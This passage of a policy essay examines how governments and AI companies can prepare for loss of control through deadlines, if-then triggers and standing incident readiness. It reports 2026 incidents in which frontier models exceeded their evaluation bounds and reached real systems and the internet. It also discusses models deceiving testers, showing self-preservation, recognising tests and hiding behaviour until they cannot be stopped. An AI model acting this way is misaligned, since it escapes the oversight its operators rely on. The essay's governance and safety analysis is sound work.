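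A date also rules out work that would take too long. In the essay *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, asked what AI companies would need if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. At a minimum, Hobbhahn argued, companies must protect their models well enough to stop most hacking operations by the most capable states, and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully scheming against them. Hobbhahn assumed that no scientific breakthrough would come in so little time, and concentrated on pushing existing methods much further, such as monitoring the reasoning that AI writes down as it works.

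Hobbhahn thought the resulting list fell well short of an adequate plan, and wanted others to write better ones. But most of the work on the list would still be useful if the date were wrong. For example, companies would still need to protect their models if such AI arrived in 2032.

### How dates fail

On the safety leaders' forecast, there is a one in four chance that AGI arrives before the government's inspectors are ready. Leaving practice until last makes this worse. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, the government will have a law and some partly trained staff who have never inspected anything. The government could reduce this risk by training a few inspectors straight away under existing powers, though that might slow down the full programme.

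The date may also pass without anything happening. An official who won a budget by warning about 2030 will find it hard to ask for more money in 2031, even if the danger is greater by then.

The people in charge may move the deadline. They may have good reasons, such as a more urgent project that needs the same staff, but outsiders often can't tell a good reason from an excuse.

### Anthropic's dated goals

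Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. The company hopes publishing them will be a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the company's safety policy, notes that Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable". The results in the first eight months were mixed.

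One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to automate the search for ways around the safeguards that stop people using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. The target date was January 2027, and the company met the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared the automated system with the outside testers it pays to find weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic had written down in February what would count as success, which made the goal easier to check, although the company also judged the result.

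In May, Anthropic postponed another target from 15 May to 30 September. The target was to research extreme security measures, such as cutting important systems off from outside networks. The company wanted the same staff to work on more ordinary security improvements first, and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, but had done less on physical security than on measuring how much isolation would slow its work.

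The decision seems reasonable, since ordinary improvements would help sooner. But measures with long lead times most need something to force work on them, and more urgent work took priority over one of these measures despite the published date.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October. An extra check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and the company had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It is now considering which goals would work better. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal, and it is the area closest to active loss of control. A broader goal partly fills the gap. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to record all its critical AI development work and search the records for concerning behaviour by AI as well as by staff.

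The order of the remaining dates is more worrying. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main security goal, to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements, is due on 1 July 2027. Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, so it could have decided to accept some risk of being late. That risk looks quite large on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. If they put the chance at 60 percent, spread evenly over the year, the chance of arrival before July is 30 percent.

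The date a company's staff find "achievable" may be later than the date people need the protection. July 2027 could still be a good management target. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has met it, because the company removes sensitive details from the public roadmap and shows the full version only to its employees, board and oversight trust.

### Postponing the AI

If preparations are going to be late, another option is to delay the AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

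Under the proposal described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the US and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Companies would share nearly everything except the models, so that outsiders could check their safety work. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's six authors, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

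Ten extra years would be enough for almost any of the programmes discussed so far, including an inspection agency that takes seven years to set up and starts late. But a slowdown, like a pause, takes time to arrange, and the same team's November forecast leaves much less time to negotiate one than the team assumed in its scenario.

The proposal faces political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. People who want faster progress have also criticized the proposal, and Semafor reports that they dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

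Nobody knows whether 2040 would be late enough. A government that treated the date as binding might allow superintelligence that year even if researchers still didn't know how to control it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland gives a condition instead of a year: nobody should build existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do so safely.

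Anthropic has tried a much smaller delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

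As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

Lifland's team estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the team thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods would cause longer delays if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies can use to make AI more capable.

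| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
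| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they could share the same mistakes. The estimates for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

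The training delay probably has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts. A waiting period keeps the newest model out of that research, and it applies again to each later model, so the delays can add up. But as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

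Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, so this is compatible with the estimate that it postpones dangerous AI by two to three days. The delay may also be more useful than a two-to-three-day postponement sounds, because Anthropic's security staff get six more weeks to prepare before the new model exists and can be stolen. But an outside agency gets only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI.

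January is partly a review date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This is better than restarting automatically, but it leaves the decision to a company that loses ground to its rivals with every extra week.

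Critics had raised this problem before Anthropic announced the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

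Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, the cap on computing power might provide about half the time needed, and the US could impose it without waiting for China. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far longer than the US lead over China, so any adequate slowdown would probably have to be international. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

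Even a year would make only a modest difference to slow programmes. Under the safety leaders' forecast, it would cut a seven-year programme's chance of being late from 50 to about 42 percent.

### Public deadlines

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he spoke at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

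allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, about eleven months before the framework is due, so someone else will soon have to champion the deadline. Even if governments finish on time, they will probably still have to pass laws and train people to enforce them, so a framework agreed in November 2027 could take several more years to have much effect.

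An earlier public deadline is about to pass. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. With five weeks left, Guterres was still urging states to begin discussions on a general framework, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. The date may have helped attract attention, but 15 months was very little time for an international agreement. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and it didn't need the agreement of the US or China.

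The AI Act also shows how a legal deadline can depend on other people's work. Its main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The proposal did not postpone the duties most relevant to loss of control, which had applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

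The Commission had a reasonable case for postponement, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. But a company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 would have done better to wait, which may make other companies less likely to prepare for the next deadline. Lawmakers could have reduced this problem by setting an earlier due date for the standards and writing simpler rules to apply if they were late.

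### When a date helps

Cybersecurity officials have set fixed dates for another threat whose arrival is uncertain, quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. Their reasoning often starts from an inequality by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, *x* + *y* > *z*. Here *x* is how many years data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break it. If the inequality holds, some secrets will come out too soon. This would happen, for example, if data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes seven and the computer arrives in 15. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to plan their move by 2028, complete the most urgent parts by 2031 and finish by 2035. Comparing *y* with *z* also works for AI, because *y* is a lead time. But *x* has no close equivalent,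 since attackers can store encrypted data now and read it later, while an AI can't cause a loss of control before it exists. It is also harder to estimate *y* for AI, because replacement encryption is already available and nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. Finally, preparing for AI can include slowing it down, whereas replacing encryption doesn't change when quantum computers arrive.

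Dates work best for measures with a known lead time. A government can estimate how long it takes to hire and train inspectors, and a company how long it takes to secure a data centre. A due date for solving alignment would be mostly a guess. Researchers could still set dates for parts of the work, such as running a particular test on every new model, as long as nobody mistakes finishing the test for solving alignment.

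The date also has to fall well before the median arrival date. On the safety leaders' forecast, a planner who will accept a one in four chance of being late needs the measure working by the end of 2030. If the planner's programmes usually run three years over, the due date should be the end of 2027. A four-year programme started now would miss that date, so the planner would have to choose a smaller one or accept more risk.

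## Preparing to act on warning signs

A trigger is an observation or forecast that people agree in advance will set off a stated action. With a good trigger, nobody has to guess the year dangerous AI will arrive, but the warning has to come early enough for the action to work.

### How to design a trigger

Suppose a government wants AI companies to tighten their security before AI can do most AI research on its own. It needs an indicator that changes well before then, such as the longest research project that AI can complete alone in a standard test. If officials think the danger starts at projects that would take a person 64 days, they might set the trigger at 4 days. They also have to decide what happens at that level and who is responsible, for example by requiring a named minister to order companies to begin a security programme. Somebody has to run the test often enough to notice when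 AI reaches 4 days, and the companies have to finish the programme before AI reaches 64 days.

The plan works only if

*W* > *D* + *C* + *L*

*W* is the warning time, from when AI reaches the trigger level until it becomes dangerous. *D* is the time to detect that AI has reached that level, *C* is the time to decide what to do, and *L* is the lead time of the action.

If the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, AI needs 16 months to get from 4-day projects to 64-day ones. Suppose the government runs the test every three months and spends a month checking the results, so detection takes up to four months. The minister then takes two months to decide, and the companies take six months to improve their security. The total is up to 12 months, which leaves at least four to spare. But if the length doubles every two months, the warning time is eight months, and the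 same plan could finish four months late.

The government could speed up its response in several ways:

| Plan | Detection | Decision | Lead time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Test every month | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Also settle the details of the order beforehand | 2 months | 0.5 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
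| Also do half of the security work now | 2 months | 0.5 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |

Only the last version fits into eight months, and it requires companies to do half of the work before there is any warning.

The government could also set the trigger lower. If the whole response takes *R* months and the indicator doubles every *τ* months, the trigger has to be below the danger level divided by 2^(*R*/*τ*). For a 12-month response, that means less than 8 days if the indicator doubles every four months, and less than 1 day if it doubles every two. So officials still need to forecast how fast AI will improve between the warning and the danger. That may be hard to get right, because AI could be speeding up its own development by then.

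### If-then commitments

In AI policy, people often call these triggers if-then commitments. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the company will delay the model unless protections Y are in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 but credits the name to an earlier paper.

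The primer's main example is AI that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to make sure that users reliably fail to get this help and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. Tests can't show exactly when a model becomes this dangerous, so the company can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest the capability is near.

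People who think dangerous AI is imminent and people who think it is very far away can agree on such a commitment. The sceptics expect it to require little more than running the tests.

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these lines. OpenAI's required it to stop developing any model whose risk was still "critical" with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Every model gets these reviews, so a misleading test score can't prevent them.

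Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, which is how passive loss of control would probably happen. A bank could still promise to retrain loan officers once its staff can no longer process a week's applications without AI. But it would have to choose that threshold without knowing when its dependence on AI becomes irreversible.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

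In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, the one for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

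The threshold may give early warning of loss of control, although it doesn't measure loss of control itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. How well people secure and monitor those systems would then matter much more.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

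Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

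Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this, since the confidence interval includes values above and below 2. The baselines may also differ. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. METR may have stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence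 that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic's August report had been more reassuring. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

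That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Publishing the estimate and its range would have let readers see how close the company was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it, which is half the warning time in the faster version of the government's plan.

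A doubling may also be a later warning than it sounds, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better software. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better software depends in turn on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats these as equally important, so researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times the output. After several months of fast progress, the easy improvements are gone and the required increase is perhaps 10 times.

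Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits this estimate, although METR has found such self-reports unreliable. If Cotra is roughly right, AI is already doing much of the research when the threshold is met. A threshold of 1.3 would give more warning, but METR's confidence interval is too wide to reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.3 from ordinary variation.

### When a forecast counts as a warning

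Anthropic's threshold covers expectations as well as observations, which can add months of warning. In its early framework, OpenAI similarly promised to strengthen its security if a model reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk.

However, the plan again depends on forecasts, and experts have been poor at forecasting this quantity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so a trigger that relied on their forecasts would not have gone off.

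"Expect" is also vague. Suppose three forecasters at a company put the chance that progress doubles within six months at 20, 40 and 70 percent. The company could say it doesn't expect a doubling, because the median is below 50 percent, or that it does, because it trusts the third forecaster most. A company that would lose money by meeting the threshold has a reason to choose the first answer.

A better trigger would name the probability, the period and the forecaster. For example, it could go off when the median forecast from an outside panel is at least a 25 percent chance of a doubling within six months. The company could also set different probabilities for different actions. It might start hiring security staff at 10 percent, since they would be useful anyway, and stop training larger models only at 50 percent.

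Outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic's announcement changed. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting periods, but the company might have introduced both even without the threshold.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, frontier models exceeded their bounds during evaluations and acted on real systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after one of these incidents affected the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks.

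In September, the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes this shift partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to evidence of misuse and a growing number of warnings from scientists.

After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time on both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

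OpenAI could evidently stop work at short notice, but a second containment failure soon after the first pause suggests that two weeks was too short to find every weakness. There is also little sign that the company had agreed on these responses in advance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

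The US government was more reluctant to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Plans that rely on governments acting on a warning therefore need to account for how officials will interpret it. Some may see a containment failure as a reason to slow down, while others may see it as evidence that the technology is powerful and that falling behind would be dangerous.

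### Whether a warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even when people can already see the smoke.

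Yudkowsky expected that no event would convince everyone that AGI was near. He thought that even shortly before it arrived, respected researchers would say it was decades away, because their own tools would still seem limited and hard to use. Anyone waiting for experts to agree would therefore wait too long.

The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. Company leaders now say publicly that progress is too fast, and one company has declared that it met its own threshold. But people still draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, as Yudkowsky predicted. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, since company staff had been saying much the same thing for some time.

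Agreeing on a trigger in advance might partly solve this problem. If governments and companies have already accepted that a certain test result calls for a pause, nobody has to be the first to say that the danger is real.

Security practitioners split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI. The foreword to the survey report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adds that the field can't agree on whether loss of control "would even be visible before it mattered". It recommends building more capacity, inside and outside government, to test AI, which might show who is right before an accident happens.

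Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists were more hopeful because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Panelists disagreed about what would lead governments to restrict a model's release. Those who expected early restrictions saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. If they are right, a company that responds responsibly to a warning could delay rules that would also bind its less careful rivals. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a release by 2028, and a 75 percent chance by 2034.

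Smaller disasters may also come too late to serve as warnings, or not at all. A system that can undermine its operators' control might have good reason to avoid causing trouble until no one could stop it.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive trigger catches more dangerous models but also wrongly flags more safe ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If a less sensitive trigger catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe models, a more sensitive one might catch 49 and wrongly flag 285.

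| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Sensitive | 49 | 1 | 285 |

If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive trigger is better, even though about six out of seven of its alarms are false. The strict trigger is better if a miss is less than about 48 times as bad. This assumes people keep responding to alarms, which they may not do after dozens of false ones. It would help if the first response were small, such as a second round of tests by a different team, with a pause only if those tests confirm the result.

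Missed alarms are more worrying because they may go unnoticed. In August, Anthropic was less confident than before that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Detecting warning signs may therefore take longer just as faster progress leaves less time for it.

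Companies can fall back on asking their staff, but the answers may be poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't made public.

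In active loss of control, the AI may also have a reason to hide what a test is meant to detect. Anthropic's August report lists several ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong. Its models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, they might be better at acting covertly, and their abilities or propensities might change suddenly as they get larger. A trigger based only on how models behave in tests could fail in all three cases. Operators also need indicators that don't depend on a model's cooperation, such as records of what it does in ordinary use.

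### Pressure to move the threshold

In 2020, many people would probably have agreed that developers should stop if a model seemed to deceive them in tests. Models have since done this, and development has continued. That may have been reasonable, because the models were too weak to do much harm. But a company can make the same argument each time a model shows a warning sign, because by then it has the model and knows that nothing terrible has happened yet.

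In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, companies will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it technically stays below the threshold. If so, the written threshold matters less than the judgement of the people applying it.

Commitments, like thresholds, can change. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account, reports that Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The company has since dropped that promise.

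Money and competition make such promises hard to keep. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research. On that reading, the acceleration that Anthropic treats as a warning sign is also central to its business plan. Martin compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

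Karnofsky anticipated this problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. A company would probably do this anyway, so the clause is honest, but it weakens the commitment most when competition is most intense. Karnofsky therefore thought that regulation would eventually have to replace voluntary commitments, and imagined that the practices might be mature enough for this about two years after the 2024 primer.

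METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer can check without legal powers. Its staff saw far more than the public could, and METR took no payment from the company. But partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the data wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill, and could require the company to get outside agreement before changing a threshold.

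## Keeping ready at all times

Standing readiness is the ability to detect a loss of control and respond to it at any time. Organisations maintain it with staff, exercises and reviews, much as a fire brigade does. It doesn't require forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive or how much time a warning will leave, but it costs money every year, including years when nothing happens.

### The readiness cycle

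Suppose a research model at an AI company starts acting outside its permitted environment late on a Saturday night. Monitoring software has to detect this and alert someone who is awake. That person needs to know whether they may stop the model without calling a manager first, and they need a way to stop it that works. Afterwards, staff have to repair the damage and decide when the model can safely run again. Investigators then work out what went wrong, and everyone practises the improved response before the next incident.

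Most of what these people need has to exist before Saturday night:

| Stage | What must exist beforehand | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring of what AI systems do, staff on call, a way for outsiders to report problems | The company, with government testers as a check |
| Escalate | Written severity levels, a named person who can decide, contact details that work at night | The company at first, then government, then an international channel if the incident crosses borders |
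| Contain | A tested way to stop the AI, and legal power to order a shutdown elsewhere | The company for its own computers, government for everyone else's |
| Recover | Backups, ways of working without the AI, a test the system has to pass before it restarts | The company and the organisations that use its AI |
| Review | Complete records, outside investigators, a duty to publish | Government or an independent body |
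| Rehearse | A schedule, a budget, someone with the authority to make people fix what went wrong | All of them, preferably together |

The company is central in the early stages because it can see what its own AI is doing and act within seconds. Government becomes essential when the AI is running on other people's computers, or when the company doesn't want to stop the AI. An international channel would probably be slower, but a country may need one to tell another country that an apparent attack wasn't deliberate.

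The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in the first two stages. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. At the end of July, OpenAI still hadn't confirmed whether it had. A written threshold is of little use in an emergency unless someone has to say promptly whether an incident has reached it.

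Escalation is also hard because serious incidents can look ordinary at first. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the reasons large cyberattacks are harder to plan for. An AI company could therefore treat any unexplained escape from a test environment as serious until somebody shows that it isn't.

### Proposals for loss-of-control emergencies

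Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government could prepare for urgent AI threats, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts are used to preparing for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

A year later, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Their RAND Europe report found no agreement on which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and other standard security tools are necessary but may not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

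Somani and colleagues want AI developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. They see this as urgent because researchers have seen early signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models. Those signs are a reason to improve detection, but they can't show which response would work, since nobody has had to respond to a large loss of control.

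In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on limiting what an AI could do if it went wrong. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios, which they placed on a scale from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, based on how severe and persistent the harm would be. They recommend checking where any AI system is used, what it can access, and what it is permitted to do.

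The bank that lets AI approve loans would first check whether a failure could spread to other banks, and then whether the AI needs any access to the payment system. If it does, the bank would decide whether the AI should be able to send money without staff approval. The bank can do all this without knowing how capable the AI is or whether it has hidden goals, which is a big advantage when tests of both are unreliable.

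Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode these limits. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Society would then have to keep its safeguards working indefinitely. In its summary, Apollo Research compares each change in the AI or its surroundings to another roll of the dice.

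Safeguards with a 99 percent chance of holding in any one year have only a 74 percent chance of holding for 30 years (0.99³⁰). At 99.9 percent a year, the chance rises to 97 percent. The *Playbook* argues that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. That holds only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the yearly risk, so their argument is a better reason to keep working on safeguards than to expect them to fail.

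The most detailed severity levels come from Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates incidents in which an AI works against its operators from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. It then proposes measures for three classes of severity:

| Class | If the AI works against its operators | If the loss of control is accidental |
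|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the affected systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing power |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

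The measures for accidents work like the automatic halts on a stock exchange, which stop trading for a while and then reset. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install many of them now with little political difficulty. But if an AI adapts to the response, people would have to authorise stronger measures step by step, and couldn't relax them until they were sure they had removed the threat, because otherwise the threat might return.

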